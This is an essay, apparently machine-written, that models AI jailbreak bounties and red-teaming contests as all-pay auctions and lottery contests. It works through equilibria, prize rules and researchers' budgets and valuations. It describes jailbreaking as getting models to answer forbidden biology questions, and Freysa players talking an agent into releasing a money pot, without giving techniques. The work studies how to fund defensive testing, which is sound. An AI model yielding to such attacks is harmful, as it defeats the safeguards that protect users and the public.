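# AI jailbreak prizes as all-pay contests with limited budgets: when equilibrium fails and how to set the prizes

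## Jailbreak prizes and the all-pay auction

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to answer requests its developer meant it to refuse, and several AI companies pay outsiders to find them. Since July 2026, OpenAI (2026) has offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards on its GPT-5.6 model, meaning a single method that gets the model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. The earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) promised $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and left smaller awards for partial success to the company's discretion, so an applicant could work for weeks and earn nothing.

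Bug bounties, jailbreak bounties and red-teaming competitions (in which people attack a system to test it) are all prize programmes, because the organiser pays for success rather than time. Every participant spends something, and most never recover it. Economists have studied such contests since the 1980s, mostly to understand lobbying, research races and job promotions, and their standard model is the all-pay auction.

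### The contest and its terms

*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) defines an auction in which each bidder submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins the item, and every bidder pays their bid. A coin flip settles a tie between two bidders. An ordinary sealed-bid auction differs only in that losers pay nothing.

In a jailbreak contest, the bid is the effort a researcher puts into trying to win, measured as money spent plus the monetary value of hours and computing. That effort can be considerable. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that when Gray Swan opened its public contest in September 2024, the best-guarded models took many hours of attempts, though clever entrants could usually break them within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and attacking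 an AI agent now takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

A researcher's valuation is what winning is worth to them, including the prize, reputation and any other gains. Their budget is the most effort they can put in. For example, a researcher who values a win at $40,000 may have only $5,000 worth of time and computing to spend on it.

Now suppose two researchers, A and B, compete for a prize of 30 (all amounts from here on are in thousands of dollars). B cares only about the money, so B values winning at 30. A would also gain 10 in reputation, so A values winning at 40. The winner gets their valuation minus their effort, and the loser still bears the cost of their effort. For now, assume each researcher has a budget of at least 30, so budgets play no part.

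A's lead could just as well come from skill. Baye and colleagues point out that a contestant with a lower cost of effort behaves exactly like one with a higher valuation, equal to the value of the prize divided by the cost of a unit of effort. If A cared only about the prize of 30, but each unit of effort cost A 0.75 and B 1, A would act as if winning were worth 30/0.75 = 40.

The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that both researchers know both valuations, that each commits to an effort without seeing the other's, and that both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain in money. It also assumes that the higher effort always wins, which the rules of a real programme may not guarantee.

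### Why no pair of definite efforts is stable

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, treats it as a steady state in which people who know from experience how the others behave have no wish to change what they do. A pure strategy here is one definite level of effort. A and B have no equilibrium in pure strategies, so an organiser cannot forecast their spending as two numbers.

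Suppose A spends 12 and B spends 8 on a prize worth 30. B loses and is out 8. B would do better by spending nothing, and better still by spending 12.1, which would win the prize and leave B 17.9 ahead. No pair of amounts in which the loser spends anything can be an equilibrium, because the loser can always save money by dropping to zero.

If B drops to zero while A stays at 12, A is making more effort than it needs to win. An effort of 1 would also win, as would 0.1 or 0.01. There is no smallest positive effort for A to settle on, and as A lowers its effort, B has a reason to compete again and outbid it.

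Even the pair of spending levels that looks most stable, A at 30 and B at zero, is not an equilibrium. B cannot beat 30 without spending more than the prize is worth, but A has no reason to spend 30 against a rival who spends nothing. Once A cuts its spending to 20, B can win by spending 20.1, for a profit of 9.9.

The remaining case is a tie. If both spend 12, each wins half the time, for an average gain of 8 to A and 3 to B. If either spends 0.1 more, that player wins for certain, and the gain rises to 27.9 for A or 17.9 for B. A small enough increase is profitable at every common effort below 30, including zero. At 30 or above, B loses money on the tie and would do better to stay out.

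### The equilibrium in mixed strategies

The researchers can still be in equilibrium if each uses a mixed strategy, which means choosing a level of effort at random from a probability distribution. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied contenders who place different values on the same political prize, and Baye and colleagues credit them with the theorem that covers A and B. With two researchers, the equilibrium is unique.

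In it, A picks an effort level uniformly at random between 0 and 30, so an effort between 5 and 10 is as likely as one between 20 and 25. B makes no effort with probability 1/4 and otherwise picks the same way as A. A mass point is a single effort level that a player picks with positive probability, so B's strategy has a mass point at zero and A's has none.

B will never spend more than 30, since even a certain win would then lose money. A can therefore secure a profit arbitrarily close to 10 by spending slightly more than 30. A can't secure more than 10, because if A always stopped short of 30, B could outspend A every time and still profit. In a mixed equilibrium, all the efforts a researcher uses must earn the same on average, or the researcher would drop the worse ones, so A's very small efforts must also earn 10. A very small effort wins only when B spends nothing, and for 40 times the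 probability of that to equal 10, B must stay out a quarter of the time.

Staying out earns B zero, so every other effort B uses must also earn zero. B wins with an effort of x when A's effort is less than x, so 30 times the probability of that must equal x. The probability is therefore x/30, which means A's effort is spread evenly from 0 to 30. A's payoff must be 10 throughout, so the same calculation gives (10 + x)/40 as the probability that B's effort is x or less.

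Each researcher is then indifferent across the whole range:

- A, spending x, expects 40 × (10 + x)/40 − x = 10.
- B, spending x, expects 30 × x/30 − x = 0.

A few values make the check concrete.

| Effort | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff | B's chance of winning | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 10 | 20% | 0 |
| 15 | 62.5% | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 24 | 85% | 10 | 80% | 0 |
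| 30 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 35 | 100% | 5 | 100% | −5 |

Spending more than 30 only wastes money. Spending nothing would also be a mistake for A, since A would then win only if B stayed out and A won the coin flip that breaks the tie, for an average payoff of 5.

In equilibrium, neither researcher can have a mass point at a positive effort such as 12, meaning a positive probability of choosing exactly that effort. Che and Gale sketch the reason in *Caps on Political Lobbying*. The argument is the same as for definite efforts. If both researchers had a mass point at 12, each would gain by moving it up slightly. If only A had one, B would never choose an effort just under 12, because slightly more than 12 would beat A's mass point. But then A could lower the mass point slightly and win just as often.

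A's expected effort is 15, the middle of the range. B's is three quarters of that, 11.25, so their combined effort averages 26.25. A wins whenever B stays out and half the time when B enters, so A's chance of winning is 1/4 + 3/8, or 62.5%. A's expected winnings are therefore 25, which leaves 10 after the 15 spent on effort. B wins 37.5% of the time, for expected winnings of 11.25, exactly what B spends on average. B's payoff of zero is an average over some wins, with gains of up to 30, and a larger number of losses.

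Che and Gale state the general formulas for a higher valuation v1 and a lower valuation v2. The stronger contestant wins with probability 1 − v2/(2·v1) and spends v2/2 on average. The weaker one spends (v2/v1)·(v2/2) on average, so total effort averages v2·(v1 + v2)/(2·v1).

These formulas imply that A's reputation gain reduces total effort, even though prestige might be expected to increase it. Without that gain, both researchers would value winning at 30. Each would choose an effort level at random, uniformly between 0 and 30, and total effort would average 30, the full value of the prize. When A values winning at 10 more, average total effort falls by 3.75. A's average effort stays at 15, so the whole drop comes from B. If A valued winning at 60, B would stay out half the time and total effort would average 22.5. Hillman and Riley reached a similar conclusion about politics: unequal valuations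 discourage the contenders who value the prize less, and keep spending low relative to what is at stake.

Oddly, A's valuation does not affect A's own behaviour. This is normal in mixed equilibria, because each side's probabilities have to keep the *other* side indifferent. Osborne and Rubinstein's (2005) lecture notes, *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, illustrate this with a night guard who may sleep and an officer who may inspect. In equilibrium, a harsher punishment for sleeping lets the officer inspect less often but does not change how often the guard sleeps.

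### What a mixed strategy can mean for real people

Presumably, few researchers choose at random how many weekends to spend on a jailbreak. Osborne and Rubinstein add that people who randomise on purpose usually do it to influence someone, as when tax authorities audit at random and want taxpayers to know it. In a mixed equilibrium, though, a player is indifferent between the options they randomise over. A earns 10 from spending either 6 or 24, so A gains nothing by randomising between them.

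One answer is that A needs to be unpredictable, because if B learned that A planned to spend 12, B would spend 12.1. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, a paper on two-person games, models this worry by having each player assign some probability to the rival discovering their strategy. Players differ in how likely they think discovery is. Almost all of them have a single best strategy, but their combined behaviour is close to the ordinary mixed equilibrium, so the equilibrium can describe what happens without requiring players to be indifferent.

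On another reading, each researcher picks a definite effort and the distribution describes only what the rival believes about it. This reading assumes less about people but also predicts less. Any effort above zero and up to 30 is a best response for A, and for B zero is one too, so an organiser who saw A spend 4 or 28 would learn nothing about whether the theory was right. Osborne and Rubinstein also consider a reading on which private and irrelevant factors, such as a person's mood, settle the choice. They object that such behaviour is fragile, because if a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can upset the equilibrium.

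For a prize programme, the most useful way to read a mixed strategy is probably as a description of a population. Osborne shows that it describes a large group whose members each do the same thing every time, in fixed proportions, as well as it describes one person who randomises every time. Suppose a contest randomly matches one researcher with A's valuation and one with B's from a large community. (Gray Swan's has about 15,000 members, according to Kahn, counted by participation in its Discord channel.) A quarter of the people in B's position never start, and the others put in anywhere from one afternoon to nearly 30. None of them randomises, but A cannot tell which of them has turned up, so A faces the same odds as against a single opponent who does.

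On this reading, A and B together spend an average of 26.25 over many contests, but that average is a poor forecast of any single contest. Their combined spending is less than 10 in one contest in eight, and in three in eight it is more than 30, which exceeds what the organiser pays out.

Real populations may not choose actions in the proportions the equilibrium predicts. Osborne and Rubinstein report results from a much simpler game with two actions per player. In equilibrium, players in the first role choose one of the actions a third of the time, but 65% of the 2,049 people in that role chose it. The figures were closer in the other role, where 82% of 1,780 people chose an action with an equilibrium probability of two thirds. The game was not a contest for a prize, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to trust the direction of the model's predictions more than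 their exact values.

A more basic difficulty is that both strategies include efforts up to 30. Liu, Qin and Wang (2025), in *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints*, start from the observation that the classic model leaves out budgets, which real contestants usually have. An independent researcher with a job and a modest allowance of computing may see that an effort of 25 would be worth making but be unable to make it. With a budget of 15, A could not carry out the equilibrium strategy half the time. B, knowing this, could win for certain with an effort slightly above 15, and would no longer have any reason to behave as before. This raises the questions of how the two would behave when budgets limit their effort, and what an organiser should do about it.

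## Deciding which contest a programme's rules create

In the all-pay auction, whoever makes more effort wins for certain. Few prize programmes work quite like that, and the difference matters. In one common alternative, A and B stop randomising and spend about a third less. An organiser who wants to predict how researchers will behave should therefore start with the programme's terms and ask four things:

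1. Whom does the organiser pay: the first finder, every finder, or the people at the top of a ranking?
2. Does more effort win for certain, or only more often?
3. Can the prize go unclaimed?
4. What does the second person to report the same flaw receive?

### Whom the organiser pays

OpenAI's biology bounty comes closest to a single prize for a single winner. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI reserved the full reward for the first prompt to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five test questions from a fresh chat. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme. The new offer is for a universal jailbreak and omits the word "first". The first-finder rule probably still holds, since OpenAI presented the new programme as a continuation of the old one, but an applicant would do well to ask, because two people who could each collect $50,000 would hardly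 be competing.

A programme can also run more than one race on the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear all ten questions, and another $10,000 for the first team to clear them with several prompts. In a simpler version, the cloud security company Cato Networks promised $10,000 to each of the first three people to break its tool for guarding AI agents, according to 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

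Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is closer to piecework than to a contest. It offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale that depends on how detailed and accurate the model's forbidden answers are. Two researchers who find different methods can both collect, so neither has to beat the other. The maximum was $15,000 in Anthropic's 2024 offer and $25,000 in its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which covered an unreleased safeguard on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

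Ordinary security bounties also pay for each finding, and can pay more. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the top figure is for exceptional critical flaws. Anthropic invites reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 and has drafted a five-level severity scale for them. It attached no sums to the levels, so there is no prize contest to model yet.

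Gray Swan's competitions mix several rules. Its latest, which released new attack scenarios until early November 2026, had $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reports. The rules of an earlier one show how such a pool can divide. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which ran in March and April 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute as a sponsor, had a pool of $171,800. It counted "breaks", meaning successful attacks, and each entrant could score one break for each forbidden behaviour on each model. The money was split as follows:

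- $86,000 was for leaderboards of the entrants with the most breaks. Between 40 and 100 people shared each leaderboard's prizes, and speed settled ties.
- $45,000 was for three pools that Gray Swan divided in proportion to breaks. If entrants made 3,000 breaks between them, each break earned $5 from a pool of $15,000.
- $25,800 was for bounties of $300, each for the first person to break one model on every behaviour in that week's set.
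- The remaining $15,000 was for newcomers and for people who found models refusing harmless requests.

An entrant in this competition was therefore in at least three contests at once, and the same hour of work could count towards all of them.

Freysa, a 2024 game, differs from the other programmes. Players paid a fee for every message they sent to an AI agent that guarded a pot of money, and a player who talked the agent into releasing the pot won it. Constellation Gate's *Break the Gate* is a similar challenge, always open, with a pot that grows for as long as the defence holds. Although every Freysa player paid, the game was not an all-pay auction, because the largest spender had no special claim to the pot and a newcomer could win it with a first message.

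### Duplicates and unclaimed prizes

When two people find the same flaw, security programmes usually pay only the first. Anthropic follows this rule in its security bounty, which covers its code and infrastructure but not jailbreaks. It also pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Its jailbreak programme requires methods to be novel, which presumably has the same effect.

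A duplicate rule brings some competition back into piecework, and how much depends on how likely the researchers are to find the same jailbreak. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and the organiser pays 30 for each new one. If they never find the same one, B collects half the time, so searching is worth 15 to B. If they always find the same one when both succeed, and each is equally likely to report it first, B collects 37.5% of the time: 25% from succeeding alone and 12.5% from reporting first when both succeed. Searching is then worth 11.25 to B.

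Even with complete overlap, B loses only a quarter of the value of searching, whereas in the all-pay auction, competition with A eliminated B's profit.

The possibility that nobody wins is a bigger departure from the all-pay model. Someone always finishes top of a leaderboard, even in a weak field, but researchers may never find a universal jailbreak, in which case the organiser keeps the money. In the all-pay equilibrium, A could win with an effort of 0.1 whenever B stayed out, and that possibility helped to determine how often B stayed out. A well-guarded AI model is just as hard to break when no other researchers enter, so such a small effort might not win even then.

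The all-pay auction would still be a usable model if everyone knew how much effort a jailbreak needed. If no effort below 10 can succeed, B stays out half the time instead of a quarter, and otherwise picks an effort uniformly between 10 and 30. A spends exactly 10 a third of the time and otherwise picks uniformly from the same range. A still expects a profit of 10 and B still expects zero, while average total effort rises only slightly, from 26.25 to 26.7. The problem is that nobody knows the minimum. It could be 10 or 100, or there could be no universal jailbreak to find.

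### When more effort only wins more often

In a lottery contest, effort works like buying raffle tickets. If contestant A spends x and contestant B spends y, A wins with probability x/(x + y) and B wins otherwise. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this form in 1980.

The lottery contest is well suited to bug hunting in particular. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) consider hackers whose time to discovery follows an exponential distribution. A hacker who has found nothing has the same chance of success in the next hour as in any earlier hour, and that chance is proportional to effort. Each hacker's probability of being first is therefore their own effort divided by the total effort of all hackers, as in the lottery contest.

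With valuations of 40 and 30, A's expected payoff is 40x/(x + y) − x and B's is 30y/(x + y) − y. Each researcher should keep adding effort until the last unit brings in just what it costs. Differentiating each payoff with respect to that researcher's own effort gives

- for A: 40y/(x + y)² = 1
- for B: 30x/(x + y)² = 1

The two left-hand sides are equal, so 40y = 30x and B spends three quarters of what A spends. Putting y = 0.75x into the second equation gives 30x = (1.75x)², so x is 9.8 and y is 7.3. Total effort is 17.1. A wins 57% of the time and expects a profit of 13.1, while B wins 43% of the time and expects 5.5.

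These amounts are fixed, not randomised. The pair is stable because neither player can gain much by spending slightly more. If B adds 0.1, B's chance of winning rises by a third of a percentage point, which is worth slightly less than the 0.1 spent. Another 0.1 would raise it by even less. In the all-pay auction, the same 0.1 could turn a tie into a certain win, which kept the two from settling on fixed amounts.

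The missing jump also explains why effort is lower. A lead is worth less when it only improves the odds, so both researchers spend less to get one. Total effort falls from 26.25 to 17.1, which leaves both researchers better off.

Reputation has the opposite effect in the lottery contest. Total effort there is v1·v2/(v1 + v2), which rises when either valuation does.

| A's valuation (B's is 30) | Total effort, all-pay auction | Total effort, lottery contest |
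|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 40 | 26.25 | 17.1 |
| 60 | 22.5 | 20 |

Suppose an organiser adds a hall of fame that only the strongest entrant, A, cares about. In the all-pay auction, this discourages the weaker entrant, B, so much that total effort falls. In the lottery contest, B barely reacts, A works harder, and total effort rises. Adding the hall of fame can therefore be right or wrong depending on how much luck is involved, so the choice of model matters.

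A tight budget is also less disruptive here. If A had only 5 to spend, A would spend all of it and B would spend 7.2, almost the same as before. There is still an equilibrium in which each spends a fixed amount, whereas in the all-pay auction B could beat A by spending slightly more than A's limit.

Most programmes probably lie somewhere between these two models. We can model them by raising each effort to a power r before working out the shares, so that A wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). With r = 1 this is the lottery contest, and as r grows the higher effort wins more reliably. Differentiating as before shows that each researcher spends their valuation times r·p·(1 − p), where p is A's chance of winning.

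Total effort is 25.1 at r = 1.5 and 26.6 at r = 1.6. The latter is slightly more than in the all-pay auction, so a little luck need not reduce total effort. At about r = 1.63, B's expected profit falls to zero. Above that, B would rather drop out than spend the amount the formula gives, so there is no longer an equilibrium in definite efforts.

Gray Swan's proportional pools use the lottery formula to set each researcher's share of the pool rather than their chance of winning all of it. A researcher who cares only about average gains is indifferent between a 40% chance of the whole pool and a certain 40% of it. If two researchers compete for a pool of 30 and their breaks are in proportion to their effort, each spends 7.5 and collects 15.

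### When there may be nothing to find

Neither model so far allows for a search that fails. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) centres on that possibility and uses bug bounties as one example. Each researcher privately knows their own cost of searching and decides only whether to search. Each searcher independently finds the flaw with the same probability. If several succeed, the organiser pays one at random. This is a simple stand-in for paying the first finder when all are equally likely to be first.

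In equilibrium, researchers search if their cost is below a cutoff equal to the prize times the chance of winning it. That chance is the probability that anyone finds the flaw divided by the expected number of searchers.

For example, suppose two researchers both value the prize at 30, their search costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30, and a searcher finds the flaw half the time. A searcher has a 50% chance of winning if the rival stays out and a 37.5% chance if the rival searches too. Each researcher therefore searches only if their cost is below a cutoff of 13.3, which happens 44% of the time, and the prize goes unclaimed about 60% of the time. With a third researcher, the cutoff drops to 12.2 because each has more competition, but the chance that someone finds the flaw rises from 40% to 49%.

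Adding researchers can sometimes lower the chance of success. In one of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, most researchers have costs close to the full value of the prize and only a few have low costs. The chance of success falls from 31.1% with two researchers to 29.2% with four, then rises again as more join. The loss is small, and they show that it cannot happen when the flaw is hard enough to find, because researchers then have little reason to fear that someone else will find it too. An organiser can probably ignore this effect for a well-defended model.

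Their more important result is that inviting an unlimited number of people does not guarantee success if even the most efficient researcher has some cost, because most will expect too much competition and stay out. In another example, costs range from a quarter of the prize to one and a quarter times the prize, and each searcher succeeds half the time. The chance that anyone finds the flaw is 48% with 10 people invited and 74% with 100, and it never reaches 80% however many are invited. Researchers who enjoy the work or want the reputation can remove this limit, because searching may cost them nothing on balance.

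The model also gives a formula for the best prize in a very large crowd. If the organiser values a find at 100, the lowest cost for any researcher is 5, and a searcher succeeds half the time, the best prize is about 26. If safeguards improve until a searcher succeeds only a quarter of the time, the best prize rises to about 40. A single prize for one winner gives the highest chance of a find, but it may not be the best choice once the organiser counts what it pays out.

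*Crowdsearch* models whether a researcher searches, but not how much effort they make. One way to include effort is to give the exponential race a deadline. Suppose a lone researcher who makes an effort of 10 finds the jailbreak half the time before the programme closes. A now spends 13.1 and B spends 5.4, for a total of 18.5, and the prize goes unclaimed 28% of the time. There is still an equilibrium in which each researcher chooses a definite effort. The gap between the two is wider than in the plain lottery contest because extra effort now helps a researcher find a jailbreak at all, as well as beat the rival. This added effect matters more to A, who is already more likely to be first and values winning more.

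### Competitors who are not after the prize

When a model is already in public use, people seeking a bounty may be competing with rivals who never submit a report. In Gal-Or and colleagues' main model, honest and malicious hackers race to find the same severe flaw. An honest hacker who finds it first receives the bounty and some reputation, while a malicious one receives whatever the flaw is worth to a criminal. The software company sets the bounty knowing how both groups will respond.

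To keep the algebra simple, Gal-Or and colleagues replace the lottery formula with a linear one. With n honest and m malicious hackers, each starts with a 1/(n + m) chance of being first. Working harder than the average of the others raises that chance by (own effort − average effort)/(n + m). Effort e costs c·e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Let K be the probability that a severe flaw survived the company's own testing, and R an honest hacker's gain from being first. An extra unit of effort is then worth K·R/(n + m) to an honest hacker and costs c·e, so the best effort is K·R/((n + m)·c). The same formula applies to malicious hackers, with their own gain and cost.

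Suppose there is one malicious hacker and one honest hacker, a flaw certainly exists, and c is 2 for both. Each would gain 0.8 in the model's units, the honest hacker from reputation alone. Both then make an effort of 0.2, and each is first half the time. A bounty of 0.8 doubles the honest hacker's effort to 0.4 and raises their chance of being first to 60%, but doesn't change the malicious hacker's effort.

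This gives the organiser a different goal from maximising total effort. A bounty is useful to the extent that it makes honest hackers, rather than malicious ones, the first to find a flaw, and effort by malicious hackers reduces its value. Gal-Or and colleagues also find that a private programme should invite fewer honest experts than the number of malicious hackers it expects, because each additional competitor in their model lowers everyone's effort.

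However, the model is limited for jailbreaks because it assumes that the hackers' chances always add up to one, so someone always finds a flaw if one exists. The model also matters less for tests on a system that the public cannot reach yet, such as Anthropic's test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because malicious hackers have little chance to join the race.

### Where the all-pay auction fits

Which contest a programme's rules create usually depends on how reliably extra effort wins, and it wins more reliably when the final score counts more separate successes. Suppose successes arrive at random, at a rate proportional to effort, and one researcher works twice as hard as another. In a race to find a single flaw, the harder worker wins two times in three. On a leaderboard where the two would average 200 and 100 breaks, the harder worker is practically certain to finish ahead, because the luck averages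 out. Luck still matters on a leaderboard when the gap is small, and a researcher who averages 110 breaks finishes ahead of one who averages 100 only about three quarters of the time.

Gray Swan's main leaderboards are therefore the best match. Each score counted many breaks, someone always won, and an entrant's break still counted if a rival found the same one. The match isn't perfect, because there were dozens of prizes and scores had a ceiling. Several strong entrants could in principle achieve every possible break, and speed would then decide between them.

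Details of scoring can stop extra effort from improving an entrant's chances. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which the best attack was the one that extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts, so an entrant who kept trying could fall in the ranking. The rules were milder in the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* run by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. Failed attempts carried no penalty of their own, but a better success rate could settle a tie, and after that the earlier submission ranked higher. Effort may also count for little when judges decide on taste. At a small contest for the DEF CON hacker conference in 2025, Gray Swan promised four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed its panel.

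| Programme and rule | Whom the organiser pays | Can the prize go unclaimed? | What a duplicate earns | Closest model | Does the all-pay auction fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, leaderboards | The 40 to 100 highest scorers | No | Full credit for each entrant | All-pay auction with several prizes | Well |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | The first finder, under the April 2026 terms | Yes | Nothing | Race with a deadline | Roughly |
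| Gray Swan, first-break bounties | The first to break one model on every behaviour | Yes | Nothing | Race with a deadline | Roughly |
| 商傳媒 on Cato Networks | The first three to succeed | Yes | Nothing after the third success | Race with three prizes | Roughly |
| Gray Swan, proportional pools | Everyone, by share of breaks | Only if nobody succeeds | Full credit for each entrant | Lottery contest | No |
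| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty | Everyone with a novel method | Yes | Presumably nothing | *Crowdsearch*, if methods overlap; otherwise piecework | No |
| Freysa | The player who talks the agent round | Yes, while the agent holds out | Nothing, once the pot is gone | A series of paid lottery tickets | No |

The programmes that roughly match an all-pay auction share the features that make it an attractive model: they offer one or a few prizes, and most of those who try get nothing. OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial success narrow the gap between winning and losing a little. If a researcher who narrowly loses can expect 5, winning a prize of 30 is worth only 25 more than losing. In an all-pay auction the highest spender wins, but in these programmes a researcher who spends half as much as a rival can still succeed first.

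In Freysa, it makes sense to decide on each message separately. With a pot of 30 and a fee of 0.1, a message is worth sending if its chance of success is better than 1 in 300, whatever the player has already spent. When the pot grows over time, as in Constellation Gate's challenge, a player may also gain by waiting, but someone else may succeed first. The all-pay auction leaves out both message-by-message decisions and waiting, because each researcher commits to a total at the start.

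The most serious objection to using the all-pay auction for any of these programmes is that finding a flaw takes luck and skill as well as effort. The model can account for skill, since Baye and colleagues showed that a more efficient researcher behaves like one with a higher valuation, so A's advantage can stand for talent. But everyone must then know how talented the others are, which is a strong assumption when the star of Gray Swan's original contest was, as Kahn reports, a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for tricking models. Luck is harder to include, because no choice of valuations can reproduce a contest in which the person who did less work wins a third of the time. For a single hard target, the all-pay auction therefore overstates how much an extra hour of work helps.

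The all-pay auction is still useful as a limiting case. An organiser can work out a decision under both the all-pay auction and the lottery contest, and act with some confidence if the two agree. Where they disagree, as they do about reputation, the organiser has to find out which model better fits the programme. Counting wins will not help much, because A wins 62.5% of the time in the all-pay auction and 57% in the lottery, and it would take hundreds of contests to tell those rates apart. A better test is whether the people who spent the most won, which requires some idea of what researchers spend.

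## Estimating what researchers can spend and what winning is worth to them

To use either model, an organiser must estimate each researcher's budget and valuation. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne and left search costs out of their model because they had no reliable proxy for them. Platforms record reports and payments, but not the time researchers spend on searches that find nothing. An AI developer can count each participant's queries, but a participant may have been able to spend more than they did.

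### From hours and accounts to a budget

An estimate of a researcher's budget is the number of hours they could work before the programme closes, multiplied by the value of an hour, plus any money available for computing. If A has ten free hours a week for ten weeks, and each hour is worth $100, A's budget is $10,000, or 10 in the running example. Another $2,000 for computing would raise it to 12.

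A researcher's budget should exclude time that cannot improve the chance of winning. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) treats the burden of meeting a platform's rules as a separate cost, which a researcher's expected payoff has to cover. If A spends ten hours applying and setting up accounts, 90 remain for the search and A's budget is 9.

Access rules and delays can shrink the budget further. Suppose the developer allows 200 queries a week and A sends 40 in an hour of testing. A can then test for only five hours a week, so the budget drops from 10 to 5, unless A can use the other five hours productively without querying the model. If there is no query limit but vetting takes three of the ten weeks, A loses 30 hours and the budget drops to 7.

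The hardest number to choose is the value of a researcher's hour, which should reflect what they give up by working on the jailbreak. A security consultant may give up $200 an hour and a student much less. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites HackerOne figures showing that most of the platform's researchers work part time and that 27% are full-time students.

An organiser should measure everyone's effort at a common hourly rate and account for differences in cost through the valuation, because lower-paid researchers can find jailbreaks just as well in an hour. For example, a student might be as skilled as the consultant but have time worth only $50 an hour. At the common rate of $100, the student's 100 hours still make a budget of 10, but each unit of effort costs the student only 0.5. By the rule from Baye and colleagues, the student acts as if a prize of 30 were worth 30/0.5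 = 60. Greater skill raises both the budget and the effective value of the prize. Someone whose time is worth $100 an hour, but who gets twice as much done in the same 100 hours, has a budget of 20 and also acts as if the prize were worth 60.

The best evidence on hours comes from *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 159 bug hunters. Of these, 87 worked on bounties for less than ten hours a week and only 16 for more than 30. The most common answer was five to ten hours.

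A researcher's budget depends on how long the programme runs. According to the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 was to last about three months, while Anthropic's 2025 test of an unreleased safeguard was open for about a week. At $100 an hour, someone with five to ten hours a week has a budget of $6,500 to $13,000 over three months, but at most $1,000 over one week. Someone with 30 hours a week has $39,000 over three months and $3,000 over one week.

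These figures are rough guides to what AI researchers can spend. The hunters reported the hours they chose to work across all programmes, and some could have found more time for a large enough prize. Akgul and colleagues recruited most of the raters from people with a published bug report in early 2020, so the sample largely missed those who had tried and given up. Hunting for bugs in websites may also attract different people from jailbreaking AI models.

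### What winning is worth

A valuation should measure the difference between winning and losing after the same effort. The prize is usually the largest part of this difference, but the advertised maximum can be far more than a typical winner receives. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, analysed Google's records from before and after it raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum for flaws in the most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while the average payment for a flaw in that tier rose from $7,417 to $16,626.

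Researchers may also doubt that they will get paid. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that OpenAI's general safety bounty, which began in July 2025 and excludes jailbreaks, had rewarded only six reports, with a recent average reward of $250. A fixed prize for clearing a fixed set of questions leaves less to the organiser's discretion. Still, if B thinks there is a 20% chance that the organiser will reject a jailbreak that works, winning is worth 24 to B instead of 30.

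Money was narrowly the most important benefit of bounty work in Akgul and colleagues' survey. They scored each benefit so that the chance of a hunter preferring one benefit to another equals the first benefit's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and career opportunities 0.091. A hunter would put money ahead of learning about 53% of the time and ahead of career opportunities about 68% of the time. Reputation and non-cash rewards such as merchandise scored near the bottom.

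Learning and enjoyment come from doing the work whether or not the researcher wins, so they reduce the cost of effort. Enjoyment can make B more willing to spend free hours on the search, but it does not give B more free hours.

Reputation does depend on winning, so it belongs directly in the valuation. A's gain of 10 looks generous compared with this survey's results, although the survey's scores only rank benefits and can't be converted into dollars. Finding a universal jailbreak of a leading model is also rarer than finding most website bugs, and probably does more for a researcher's career.

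A non-disclosure agreement can take away much of that gain. The OpenAI and Anthropic jailbreak bounties require one. If A's gain of 10 came entirely from publishing the method, A would now value winning at 30, the same as B. A might keep part of the gain if the company names the winner publicly. The loss may be small for a typical bug hunter. When choosing a programme, hunters scored the freedom to disclose at 0.027 and the expected reward at 0.120. But they valued reading other people's disclosed reports, mostly to learn from them.

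The price a jailbreak would sell for elsewhere reduces the value of winning only if the researcher could still sell it after losing. Suppose A is able and willing to sell it for 12. If the sale is still possible after B has reported the same jailbreak and won, losing leaves A with 12, so winning is worth only 28 more than losing. If the developer fixes the flaw as soon as B reports it, losing leaves A with nothing and the valuation stays at 40. If the outside price is more than 40, A has no financial reason to report the jailbreak.

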